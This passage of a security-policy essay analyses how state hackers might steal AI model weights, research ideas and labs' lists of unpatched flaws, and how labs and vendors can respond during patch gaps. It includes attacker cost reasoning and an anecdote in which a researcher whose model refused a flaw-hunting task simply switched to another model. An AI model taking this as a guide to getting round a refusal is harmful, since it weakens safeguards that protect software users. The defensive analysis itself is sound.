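Passwords and session tokens can be even smaller, and they are often the most useful things to steal first because they can provide lasting access. Labs limit how much customers can ask their models, partly to prevent distillation, which means training one model on another's output. RAND describes how an intruder with an employee's login might reset the count for a customer account and keep querying the model. Distillation can also succeed without a break-in. In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of using it on a large scale to copy abilities from American models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

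Research ideas may be the hardest thing to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier analysis to the techniques and know-how that improve models. Labs can keep weights on a few secure servers, but these ideas are spread across code, documents, messages and employees' memories. Some can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The extension in the BlueMoon attacks could also capture ideas from a screen, because the attackers could give it keywords and have it take a screenshot whenever one appeared on a web page.

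Stealing several years' worth of such ideas could save a rival a great deal of time and money. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. But the rival would still need chips, data and skilled staff to train a model, whereas a thief with the weights needs only enough computing power to run the model. A state would therefore prefer the weights if it wants the model's abilities immediately, but might prefer the ideas if it wants to build its own models.

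### The lab's own list of unpatched flaws

AI labs now have another secret that a hacking group could use directly. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the company's Astra model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Until users can install a patch for a flaw that a model finds, the lab may hold working instructions for breaking into their computers.

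Even a lab that reports every flaw promptly will build up a large stock of unpatched ones. If its models find 100 flaws a month in other companies' software and vendors take three months to patch each one, the lab will know of about 300 unpatched flaws at any time. The real numbers may be very different, but the stock grows whenever models find flaws faster than vendors patch them.

RAND considered an attacker with 50 zero-days a different kind of threat from one with two. A few zero-days can get an attacker past some defences, but many can also defeat the monitoring software and extra layers that should catch the intrusion. In 2024, RAND expected capable states to get flaws on this scale through their laws or by spying on security experts. A group that copied a lab's list of flaws could get them in minutes, and limits designed to slow the theft of terabytes would not prevent it.

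Hackers have obtained such secrets before. RAND reports that Chinese groups have acquired exploits from the US National Security Agency (NSA) several times, and used one for at least four years before anyone discovered it. Another exploit attributed to the NSA, EternalBlue, leaked online in 2017 and helped spread the WannaCry ransomware, which infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries.

A lab's list of flaws would usually lose its value sooner than an intelligence agency's, because the agency keeps flaws secret so that it can use them, while a lab that follows normal practice reports them for repair. A state may also be able to find many of the same flaws with its own AI. Axios reported in June 2026 that some open-source models were already finding flaws about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Some entries might not include an exploit, but this offers little protection, because a detailed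 report on an unpatched flaw could be as useful as a patch for writing one. Mythos Preview needed only 31 minutes to produce its first test exploit for a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already patched.

The theft could also be more dangerous because these flaws are short-lived. The thief would know that patches for everything on the list were coming and so, as in the threshold model, would have little reason to hold back. Stealing one lab's list could therefore lead to surges against many products at once, before their vendors had finished patching them. If the lab discovered the theft, it would have to warn the vendors, who would probably rush out their patches, as Microsoft did with Exchange. That would give the thief even more reason to attack immediately.

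Little is publicly known about how labs store these lists. OpenAI's framework gives model weights, training data and customer data as examples of critical assets, but not undisclosed flaws. Anthropic's 2025 standard focuses on weights, though the company says its wider security programme covers other intellectual property. Either company may protect its flaw reports well without saying so publicly.

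### Has a surge already reached an AI developer?

Volexity did not name the technology companies among the victims of the Ivanti attacks, so an AI developer could have been one of them. None of the BlueMoon targets that Proofpoint described was an AI lab.

Hackers have broken into companies that now develop or supply AI. RAND mentions Operation Aurora, in which hackers stole trade secrets from Google and other US companies, and Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers and broke into Microsoft and Nvidia. Both relied partly on deceiving employees. These cases show that outsiders can steal secrets from companies with large security teams, but neither was a surge around a patch or is known to have involved a leading model's weights.

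RAND counts one definite and one arguable case of a leading model's weights getting out, citing press reports about models from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. The press described both as leaks, not break-ins.

The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that attackers have never reached model weights during a surge. Copying weights leaves the originals in place, so a lab may not notice the theft, and a lab that does notice may have reasons to keep quiet. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said the public never learns of the vast majority of attacks by the best-resourced states.

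## Does forcing a state to use up its exploits buy an AI lab time?

Forcing a state to use up its exploits can buy a lab time if the state would rather have kept them for later. The argument is that good exploits are scarce, each use of one risks exposing it, and an intruder needs several to get through a well-defended lab. A state that wants to save its exploits for other targets will therefore delay the theft or give it up. But a state loses almost nothing by using an exploit that is about to stop working, so this deterrent is weakest just before a patch, when the state is most eager to attack.

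### Are good exploits scarce?

Exploits for the best-protected products are expensive and hard to find. In 2024 the exploit broker Crowdfense reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for a way into an iPhone and up to $3 million for one into Chrome (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, 2026). An Atlantic Council report based on interviews with security researchers and intelligence officials concluded that exploitable zero-days are difficult to find, according to Uren (2025). Charrier and colleagues attributed at least ten zero-days to Chinese espionage groups in 2025, twice as many as in 2024, though they could count only detected ones.

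Exploits for edge devices are easier to replace. Charrier and colleagues found that these devices often had basic programming mistakes that attackers could easily exploit. UNC5221 was using a new Ivanti zero-day about eleven months after its first two became public. The group that attacked Barracuda's gateways was using a second zero-day about six months after the patch for the first. These intervals give a rough idea of how long losing an exploit might delay a group. The real delay could have been much shorter, because either group may already have had the replacement or been attacking through other products in the meantime.

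The cost of exploits alone is unlikely to stop a state. Four exploits at $5 million each would cost $20 million, far less than developing a leading AI model. Skilled people are harder to get, but states can make their work easier by stealing technical information. Charrier and colleagues describe a 2025 Chinese campaign that stole intellectual property, possibly including source code, from technology companies. The hackers could use it to find new flaws in those companies' products.

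### Does using an exploit mean losing it?

Often it does, but a state can keep an exploit for some time after using it, as in the FortiGate attacks. Public records also undercount the exploits that states have used up because, as Pesoli and colleagues point out, vendors patch some exploited flaws without a full public account of what happened.

A state can lose an exploit and still keep the access it gained with it, as happened in the Barracuda case. A state that expects to keep its access may think getting into an AI lab is worth losing one exploit.

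The state can also use the same exploit against many victims. If one of the devices hacked in the Ivanti surge had belonged to an AI lab, the attackers would have given up almost nothing extra to break into it. Forcing a state to use up an exploit deters it more when the exploit works only against that lab, because the state then gets nothing else in return.

### Do strong defences force a state to use several?

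Evidence from well-protected products suggests that strong defences make attacks harder. Charrier and colleagues report that several of the attacks on phones discovered in 2025 combined three or more flaws. BlueMoon also needed three. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days exploited in 2025. Charrier and colleagues take this as a sign that better browser defences are working, although attackers may also have become better at hiding.

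But attackers can go around strong defences. Pesoli and colleagues argue that attackers choose the easiest reliable route, which may be a stolen login, a deceptive email or a bribed employee. They cite Verizon's 2025 figures, in which 20% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, 22% with misused logins and 16% with phishing. Mandiant found a higher share for exploits, 33% of the cases it investigated where it could identify the way in. Neither set of figures covers only states, but both show that intruders often don't need an exploit to get in. If a state had one administrator's login at a lab, it could avoid using any exploit after the first.

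### What if only one exploit is about to expire?

If stealing from a lab takes several exploits, the lab keeps some of its protection when one of them is about to be patched. In the threshold model's worked example, an exploit's owner loses about 0.56 in future value by using it while it is secret, and about 0.02 by using it when it is about to expire. Suppose a theft needs three exploits and the losses add up. The total loss is 1.68 if all three are secret and 1.14 if one is about to expire, which is about a third less. If the theft needed only the expiring exploit, the loss would fall by 96%.

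This assumes that the other two exploits would still be useful elsewhere. An exploit for Windows probably would be, since the state could combine it with a different browser exploit. But suppose the state has an exploit for a lab's internal software and can reach that software only through a flaw in the lab's VPN. Once the lab patches the VPN, the exploit for the internal software is useless until the state finds another way in, so the state has good reason to use both before the patch.

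The state may not have to use all its exploits at once. It can use the expiring exploit to gain lasting access and save the others for later. The lab's inner defences then give staff more time to find the intruder before the theft, though they do not prevent the break-in.

Haste can help the lab too, because hurried attackers make mistakes, as the developer of the BlueMoon kit may have done. But a state that had prepared to attack a particular lab might make few such mistakes. Even a crude attack can succeed if it comes through a device that nobody at the lab is monitoring, and many edge devices are unmonitored.

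### Will AI make states use their exploits sooner?

AI tools that find old flaws threaten a state's whole stock of exploits, whereas a coming patch usually threatens only one. Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the forum post *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days* suggested that holders of secret exploits might expect defenders to find the flaws soon and so use the exploits as much as possible before then. Its author admits to having little background in cybersecurity.

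Defenders have been finding more flaws. Mosk cites Anthropic's report that the companies with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of which they had not yet disclosed. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that monthly disclosures across all software rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "vulnerabilities"* (2026) reports that Microsoft's September update fixed roughly 972 flaws, a record.

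AI also makes it easier to find an undisclosed flaw from a hint. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy, whose AI agents could locate such a flaw in open-source software when he knew only roughly what it was about. He could have exploited it well before the patch. A group that once needed a copy of another group's exploit may therefore now need only a tip-off.

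In the threshold model's worked example, each period lasts about four months, and the owner of a secret exploit attacks at 44% of opportunities. That share rises to 62% if AI adds a 10% chance in each period that defenders find the flaw, whether or not the owner uses it, and to 87% if the added chance is 50%. This would mean more attacks throughout the year, but not necessarily a surge on a particular date. A surge across many products is more likely if states learn suddenly that defenders have a much better tool.

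There is no clear sign yet that states are emptying their stockpiles of exploits. Greig reports that Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, up from 127 in all of 2025, but attributed the rise to faster attacks on dangerous flaws rather than "a flood of new zero-days". Mosk found that the companies with early access to Mythos Preview consistently had about four zero-days a month.

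These figures do not rule out a moderate increase in early use, because Mosk's data are precise enough to exclude a doubling of attacks on these companies' products but not a smaller change. States could also have used some exploits early while defenders removed other flaws before anyone exploited them, so that the two effects cancelled out. And a careful state might have used exploits in 2026 that nobody will detect until later.

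### Would AI find the flaws that states value most?

States have less reason to hurry to use their exploits if AI models don't find the flaws those exploits rely on. A state may hold flaws of a kind that models miss, or flaws in software that few people outside the target organisation can examine. Pesoli and colleagues add that a flaw is valuable to an attacker only if it can become part of a reliable attack, so models might find many flaws without finding the ones used in the best exploits.

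The evidence suggests that AI is finding valuable flaws as well as trivial ones. Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, reports that flaws found by AI were more likely than others to let an attacker run commands remotely. Mosk found that companies with Mythos Preview disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws as before, relative to Chinese firms. A better test would be how many of these flaws were in a state's stockpile, but that isn't known.

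States may also move to software that AI has searched less thoroughly, as independent researchers already have. Mosk found that researchers who had worked only on the products of companies with Mythos Preview reported 57% fewer flaws in those products after its launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products. An AI lab that relies on unusual internal software could therefore become a better target for a state's long-lived exploits, unless the lab searches that software with its own models.

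AI discovery of flaws probably disrupts attacks that combine several exploits the most, because finding one flaw can stop the whole attack. If each of three flaws has an independent 10% chance of being discovered in a given period, there is a 73% chance that all three remain undiscovered. If each has a 50% chance, that falls to about 13%. This helps a lab that can only be breached with several exploits, but it also gives a state that already has all three more reason to use them soon.

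### Might a state still wait?

A state may still wait if it expects a much better target. Suppose it can use an exploit only once, and the exploit has a 50% chance of still working in a year. Waiting makes sense if the target will be worth more than twice as much by then. That could easily be true of an AI lab, whose next model may be far more capable than its current one. But the state could use the exploit now to gain lasting access and steal the better model later, which would remove much of the reason to wait.

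States may also feel no hurry to use an exploit before it is patched because they expect to replace it easily. But then they would lose little if an attack exposed the exploit, so they would attack whenever they found a worthwhile target. There might be fewer surges as a result. This could be worse for a lab than a surge, because the risk of losing exploits would hardly deter these states at any time.

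Used-up exploits are already getting easier to replace. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that a researcher has used Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, to find new flaws. But British and American government evaluators judged Kimi K3 well below the leading models at hacking. beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* quotes Fortune's account of hackers who used an AI model to find and exploit a zero-day and were planning mass attacks. Google believes it may have prevented those attacks by intervening.

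Kelli Vanderlee of Google told The Record that, for now, attackers might find it more efficient to have AI analyse patches and published exploits than to find new flaws. This would make a state less dependent on its secret stock of exploits, at least against organisations that are slow to patch. Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, also describes attackers using several AI agents together to speed up intrusions. Such tools could let a group follow up more victims than its staff can handle now.

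### How are exploit sellers and buyers responding?

In *Introducing the Half-Day*, Claudia d'Antoine (2026) of the New York security firm Margin Research proposes the name "half-day" for an exploit that uses a flaw still unknown to the vendor, but in software that AI models search heavily. Buyers have to assume that such a flaw won't stay secret for long, so d'Antoine argues that they must weigh the risk of losing an exploit much earlier than before.

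The market makes this hard because buyers generally can't inspect an exploit before paying for it, and its value may fall while they decide. D'Antoine warns that a buyer may also find that a rival has the same exploit, which is another reason to use it quickly.

Exploits with shorter lives are not necessarily cheaper to buy. Pesoli and colleagues expect low-quality reports of flaws to become cheap while reliable combinations of exploits stay expensive. A $3 million exploit would cost about $36,000 a month if it lasted 6.9 years, the average lifetime Ablon and Bogart estimated, but $500,000 a month if it lasted six months. A state that paid the same price for a much shorter-lived exploit would have to use it more intensively to get as much from it.

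### Which flaws should a government keep secret?

When a government learns of a flaw, it can tell the vendor or keep the flaw for its own hackers. The United States makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules were long secret. White House officials released a heavily redacted version of the rules in 2015, according to The Intercept's *Ex-White House Officials Criticize Vague Rules Around Disclosure of Hacking Tools* (2016). The FBI later bought an exploit to open a mass shooter's iPhone and did not disclose the flaw.

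In a 2014 White House blog post, Michael Daniel, then President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, explained some of how officials decided whether to disclose a flaw. They asked how badly they needed the intelligence, how likely someone else was to discover the flaw and whether they could use it for a short time before disclosing it. In *After the Flood* (September 2026), Jason Healey and Daniel argued that AI finds so many flaws that the United States needs to change how it decides which ones to keep secret.

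Of the factors in Daniel's earlier test, AI most changes the chance that someone else will find the flaw. Ablon and Bogart estimated that chance at about 5.7% a year for the exploits they studied. If a rival's model is likely to find a flaw within months, keeping it secret yields little intelligence and leaves the country's own companies, including its AI labs, exposed. This favours early disclosure of flaws in widely used software. The case for secrecy is stronger for flaws in systems that only an adversary uses, because fewer defenders are searching those systems and fewer domestic companies are at risk.

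Governments are also more tempted to use a flaw briefly before disclosing it when the flaw won't last. If several did this, attacks would rise before disclosure even when no information had leaked. Healey (2026) makes the related argument in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* that widespread flaws may again cause more incidents than deceptive intrusions do, as in 2003, when the SQL Slammer worm led an investment bank to cut itself off from the internet for a week.

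Governments and companies are also trying to speed up repairs. An initiative called Gold Eagle aims to coordinate how organisations check, disclose and fix flaws found by AI, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Faster repairs would leave states with fewer usable exploits. But sharing flaws more widely before they are patched raises the risk of a leak, as with Microsoft's partner programme.

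### When do burned exploits measure a lab's security?

Counting the exploits a state would have to use up is most useful when a lab tests its own defences. Testers can assume, for example, that an intruder already has a working exploit for the VPN, and count how many more it would need to reach the model weights. They should use the route that needs the fewest, which may be none if the intruder can steal the right login. In that case, a coming patch for the VPN could remove the whole deterrent. Much of the deterrent remains if the intruder would need two more exploits that the state values for other purposes.

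Counting burned exploits after an attack is much less informative. A lab that finds four may have strong defences that forced the intruder to use them all, or it may just have good monitoring. If it finds none, someone may still have stolen its weights using an employee's login. And if the state used the same exploits on thousands of other organisations, their loss is weak evidence of how much it was willing to give up to reach the lab.

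Even with an accurate count of exploits, a lab can't work out how much time it has gained without estimating how quickly the state could replace them. It needs to repeat that estimate as models improve, because three exploits that took a skilled team a year to build might take much less time to replace if the team uses AI. The intervals of six and eleven months in the Barracuda and Ivanti cases date from before Mythos Preview, so a lab should not assume that forcing a state to use up an exploit today would gain it that much time.

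## What can defenders do before a patch is installed?

Before a patch exists, the owner of a vulnerable device can disconnect it or apply the vendor's mitigation, if there is one. Both work best in the first hours after disclosure, and the vendor decides how much warning owners get. In January 2024, mass attacks on Ivanti's VPNs began the day after disclosure. Eight days after that, the US government ordered its agencies to apply the mitigation.

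### Should a vendor disclose a flaw before it has a patch?

In the month after Volexity reported two flaws in Ivanti's software, Ivanti could either announce them once it had a mitigation or stay silent until it had patches. It announced them with a mitigation on 10 January, three weeks before the first patch.

The main argument for announcing the flaws early is that attackers were already using them, so secrecy mostly kept customers from protecting themselves. According to The Register, Christopher Glyer of Microsoft said that anyone who had not applied the mitigation on 10 January had a "reasonable chance" of having been exploited. A customer who applied the mitigation that day and had not already been breached probably avoided the surge.

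But the attackers could also read the announcement, and within days investigators knew of more than 1,700 hacked devices. Unit 42 (2024) suggests that the attackers widened their campaign to get as much as they could before organisations patched or applied the mitigation. In the cases it handled from this period, the intruders copied the device's settings, including users' logins, but went no further into the network. Working exploits were public by 16 January, two weeks before the first patches, and criminals began attacking too.

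Staying silent until the patches were ready would have prevented the surge only if the attackers had not learned some other way that they were about to lose their exploits. A surge against customers with no mitigation might have reached 5,000 devices. In that case, waiting for the patches would have meant fewer victims on average only if the chance of such a surge was below 34% (1,700 divided by 5,000). At 10,000 devices, the chance would have to be below 17%. Both surge totals are guesses, and the comparison leaves out the victims the group would have kept spying on quietly.

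Patches can also take longer than a vendor expects. Ivanti released its first patches later than planned, and it did not have a fixed version for every supported release until 14 February, five weeks after disclosure. It could not easily have warned customers privately either. It says more than 40,000 companies use its products, and a warning sent to that many would soon leak.

Ivanti was therefore probably right to disclose when it had a mitigation, and disclosing sooner might have been better. A vendor can more easily justify waiting to disclose when it has no mitigation and a patch is only days away.

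### How can vendors shorten the dangerous period?

A vendor that can update its customers' devices itself largely avoids the dilemma. Barracuda patched every gateway before it told the public about the flaw. Ivanti's customers had to download a mitigation file and load it onto each device, and some who did may still have been exposed. WA SOC's *CISA Issues Emergency Directive on Ivanti Vulnerabilities* (2024), from Western Australia's government security centre, repeats Ivanti's warning that sending new settings to a device could undo the mitigation.

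Vendors can fix services they run themselves even faster. The newsletter tl;dr sec describes a flaw, found by researchers at Wiz, that let users run commands on the servers of the code-hosting company GitHub. GitHub fixed its own service within six hours, searched its records for a trace the exploit would have left, and found none. Customers who ran GitHub's software on their own servers had to install the update themselves. But with central control, a faulty update can also reach everyone at once, and a hacker who takes over the update system can reach every customer.

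Open-source projects can close the patch gap by publishing a fix's source code and the finished update on the same day. This is harder when several products use the same code. Edge, Brave and Vivaldi need Chromium's fixes to build their own updates, so Google would have to share the fixes with those browsers' developers privately, and someone could leak them.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who get advance warning. If each of 100 partners has an independent 1% chance of leaking a given warning, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. With 20 partners, the chance is 18%. Microsoft's limits on the early details it gives Chinese companies follow this logic, but a security company that gets no warning cannot prepare protection for its customers.

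Google has shortened Chrome's patch gap by releasing new versions more often. *Fresher features, faster fixes* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026) describes Chrome's move from a four-week to a two-week release cycle on 8 September 2026. The move came five days after the BlueMoon fix reached the general release, but Google had announced it in March, so it was not a response to BlueMoon. Mark Kelly of Proofpoint told Martin that a four-week gap had historically been "pretty reasonable", because attackers rarely managed to turn a fix into a working exploit in that time.

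If the gap had been 14 days instead of 27, the fix published on 7 August would have reached users on 21 August, a week before the first BlueMoon attack that Proofpoint saw. But the attackers might have worked faster too, since AI models have built exploits from browser fixes in hours. Chrome has also had weekly security updates since 2023 (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026, *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle*), but the BlueMoon fix took almost four weeks. A faster schedule helps only if developers put the fix into the next update. Organisations also have to choose the faster version, because Google still offers a slower one to businesses that cannot keep up.

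### Can a flaw stay secret while developers repair it?

Researchers and vendors usually keep a flaw secret while it is being fixed, a period called an embargo. AI makes this harder because an attacker may need only a hint. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026) describes a case in which Anil Madhavapeddy, a maintainer of the programming language OCaml, and his colleagues shared a patch for discussion. Within about ten minutes, someone was sending his website requests that tested for the type of flaw the patch fixed. Developers would normally have discussed the patch for a few days and released it within a week or two.

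The ten-minute delay suggests that automated programs were watching the public code, but it does not prove it. Attackers constantly test websites for common flaws, so some of the requests might have arrived anyway. The requests also followed a visible patch, which contains much more information than a rumour.

Madhavapeddy's own search is better evidence that a rumour can be enough to find a flaw, because his AI agents found one from a rough idea of it. Anthropic's Claude Fable refused the task, so he switched to the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, which shows that one company's safeguards don't solve the problem. But he is an expert on the software, and someone who didn't know it as well might have needed longer with the same hint.

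If attackers can find a flaw from hints, developers have to be careful about more than its details. Orange Tsai left the product's name out of his 2021 announcement about the Exchange flaws. Today the name and a rough description might be enough for an attacker to find such flaws. A vendor that tells customers to expect an urgent update to a particular feature next week may prompt attackers to search that feature for the flaw.

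Maintainers also have more to fix. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, said the project had received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in the month before he wrote. About three quarters contained something that needed attention. GitHub used to take two or three days to give a flaw its public catalogue number, but now takes three to four weeks.

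According to a reader's summary on Schneier's blog, Madhavapeddy has proposed developing fixes in private, releasing updates continuously and having large internet companies filter out attacks before they reach a website. Private development hides the fix, which is the most useful hint for attackers. However, it also shuts out volunteers who might have caught a mistake, and it fails if anyone talks, as happened the day before the PHP patches of October 2026. Filtering can protect many websites within hours, but it doesn't protect a VPN whose traffic bypasses those companies.

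AI therefore makes both of Ivanti's options riskier. If a vendor announces a flaw before it has a patch, other attackers might now use the announcement to build an exploit in hours, rather than the six days it took for exploits to become public in 2024. Staying silent for a month is also riskier, because more people can discover the flaw in that time. Vendors now have more reason to prepare a mitigation quickly and install it automatically.

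### What did the US government's Ivanti orders achieve?

CISA can order most civilian federal agencies to act against a serious threat, though not the military or the intelligence agencies. On 19 January 2024, CISA's *ED 24-01* required them to apply Ivanti's mitigation by the end of 22 January, run the company's tool for detecting altered files, and disconnect any device that showed signs of an intruder. About 15 agencies used the products, according to The Record's *Ivanti vulnerabilities are being exploited widely, CISA says in emergency directive*, and a CISA official said attackers had already targeted some of them.

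The order relied on the mitigation and the tool, and Ivanti had told Cybersecurity Dive a few days earlier that it was confident in both. By the end of January, attackers had found ways around them. On 31 January CISA ordered agencies to disconnect every affected device by the end of 2 February, whether or not it showed signs of an intruder.

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 January | Ivanti discloses the flaws and offers a mitigation |
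| 11 January | Mass attacks begin |
| 19 January | CISA orders agencies to apply the mitigation by 22 January |
| 23 January | An intruder plants a web shell on one of CISA's own Ivanti devices |
| 31 January | Ivanti releases its first patches, and CISA orders agencies to disconnect all devices by 2 February |
| 12 February | Deadline for reconnected devices to receive the fix for a newly disclosed flaw |
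| 1 March | Deadline for replacing the passwords of accounts linked to the devices |

Before reconnecting a device, an agency had to reset and rebuild it, install the patch, and replace the passwords, keys and certificates it held. The agency also had to assume that intruders had compromised the network accounts associated with the device. On 2 February, Singapore's cybersecurity agency, CSA, gave similar advice to disconnect devices (*Active Exploitation of Zero Day Vulnerabilities in Ivanti Connect Secure*, 2024).

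No public count compares break-ins at federal agencies before and after either order, so there is little evidence of how much the orders helped. New attackers cannot get in through a disconnected VPN, so the second order must have protected any device that had not already been compromised. But its deadline came 23 days after disclosure, when most of the known surge was long over. Outside the government, many owners kept their devices online. Unit 42 could still see more than 28,000 on the internet at the end of January.

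CISA was among the victims. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the intruder planted the web shell the day after the agency's own deadline and used it several times over two days. CISA knew what to look for, but its scans didn't detect the activity until 26 January, three days after the intruder planted the shell. The device was connected to a system holding security plans for chemical facilities. CISA (2024) found no evidence that anyone had taken data but could not rule out unauthorised access, so it notified organisations representing more than 100,000 people. The public accounts don't establish whether CISA had applied the mitigation to the device.

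### How fast must federal agencies patch now?

On 10 June 2026 CISA issued a broader order, Binding Operational Directive 26-04, partly because AI may leave defenders less time between a patch's release and attacks on the flaw it fixes. The deadlines for security updates range from three to 60 days, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. Each deadline depends on whether the device is reachable from outside, whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they can automate the whole attack and how much control it gives them.

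For the most urgent flaws, agencies must also check whether someone broke in before they installed the patch. This may be the more valuable requirement, because the three-day deadline would have been too slow for the Ivanti surge. Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) calls the deadline "extremely aggressive" and notes that it assumes a patch or mitigation exists. If Ivanti had disclosed the flaws with neither, agencies would have needed more than the deadline to know what to do.

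FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, also requires its suppliers to adopt rules that match the directive by 7 December 2026. An AI lab that sells through an approved cloud service may therefore have to meet similar deadlines for that service, even though the directive does not cover the rest of its network.

### In what order should an organisation act?

Disconnecting the device is the surest way to stop new break-ins, but it doesn't remove an intruder who has already moved to other systems. A mitigation keeps the device working but limits some functions. Ivanti's mitigation, for example, disabled or degraded several features that administrators use to manage the VPN.

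Investigators need to copy a device's memory before anyone restarts the device, because some malware exists only in memory. In 2024, CISA ordered agencies to run Ivanti's detection tool immediately after applying the mitigation, but the tool restarted the device, which could have destroyed evidence. Under the guidance that accompanies the 2026 directive, agencies should instead collect data from memory before they patch.

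Defenders should look for intruders beyond the vulnerable device. CISA's *Threat Actors Exploit Multiple Vulnerabilities in Ivanti Connect Secure and Policy Secure* (2024) recommends checking connected machines when owners cannot inspect the VPN itself, and assuming that attackers have stolen the logins stored on it. Defenders have to keep looking after they install the patch, since CISA warned that a skilled intruder might lie dormant indefinitely.

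Owners should cancel sessions and replace keys only after they have closed the flaw or disconnected the device, because otherwise an attacker can steal the new sessions and keys. Leaving old sessions active would let an intruder return after the patch, as with Citrix Bleed.

### What should an AI lab do in the first hours?

A lab could adapt the timetable in CISA's 2026 guidance. When CISA adds a flaw to its public list of flaws under attack, an agency should take no more than two hours to decide whether the flaw is among the most urgent and, if so, assemble a response team. It should collect evidence and install critical patches within 24 hours, start isolating affected systems between hours six and 24, and spend the second day looking for stolen data or hidden access. A lab should start the timetable at the first credible report, because attackers won't wait for CISA to update its list.

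Within an hour, a lab should be able to disconnect its staff VPN, any SharePoint or Exchange server it runs itself, and the links from ordinary office computers to research systems. It should also be able to block outgoing traffic from the machines that store model weights. Training can continue if it doesn't depend on those connections. The systems that serve paying customers are much more expensive to switch off, so they need a separate network entry point that the lab can keep open when it closes the others. To do all this within an hour, the engineer on duty needs to be able to act without waiting for an executive's permission.

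No path to the weights should depend on the VPN being secure. A lab can test this by assuming that an attacker has full control of the VPN and can read every login that passes through it. The attacker should still be unable to reach the weight storage, approve a request for access or obtain the keys that decrypt the weights. The lab's logs and emergency controls should also be out of reach, or the attacker could erase evidence and undo an emergency disconnection. CISA also advises response teams to communicate over systems the intruder could not have compromised. Isolating the weights this way slows work, because staff who handle them may need to use dedicated computers or come into the office.

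### When should a lab assume that someone has broken in?

A lab should investigate as if it had an intruder when attackers were exploiting a flaw before the lab closed it, the affected device was reachable from the internet, and the attack needed no login. Every unprotected Ivanti VPN met these conditions on 11 January 2024. A browser flaw like BlueMoon's, which required an employee to open a particular page, would call for the same investigation only if the lab found that someone had received the link.

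Most devices that meet these conditions will be clean. In the Ivanti and Barracuda attacks, investigators found intruders on roughly 3% to 6% of devices. The risk was probably higher for Ivanti owners who had not applied the mitigation, and an AI lab might attract more attention than most victims. But even a 3% chance is enough to justify a search. At that rate, a $500,000 investigation that reliably stops an intruder pays for itself if an undetected intrusion would cost the lab more than about $17 million.

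### What does each step cost?

If 1,000 employees cannot work without the VPN and each person's time is worth $150 an hour, disconnecting it would cost $150,000 an hour, or $1.2 million for an eight-hour day. Keeping it off for the 15 working days between Ivanti's disclosure and its first patches would cost $18 million. The other costs are smaller or harder to estimate.

| Step | Lost work | Risk that remains |
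|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the VPN | $150,000 an hour in this example | Intruders elsewhere in the network |
| Apply a mitigation | Some management functions, and perhaps a short outage | Attackers may find a way around it |
| Cancel every session | About $25,000 if each person loses ten minutes | Stolen passwords and keys |
| Replace passwords, keys and certificates | Automated jobs may fail until staff update them | Access hidden on other machines |
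| Reset and rebuild the device | Three to four hours for the reset alone, according to Tech Newsday's *Warning* | Malware that survives a reset |

Being disconnected for the first hour is a small disruption compared with the possible loss of a model, but three weeks is not, and a lab facing that much disruption will be tempted to reconnect too early. A second way for staff to log in, built on a different vendor's software, would prevent most of the disruption. It would also give attackers another product to search for flaws, so the lab should keep it switched off until staff need it.

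Vendors and researchers disclose more than 10,000 flaws a month, so a lab cannot disconnect its VPN for every one. It could disconnect only for credible reports of a flaw that lets outsiders into one of the lab's internet-facing products without a login. Even a rumour might be enough, now that AI agents can work from one. If the example lab disconnected four times a year, for a working day each time, it would lose $4.8 million a year if staff had no other way to connect.
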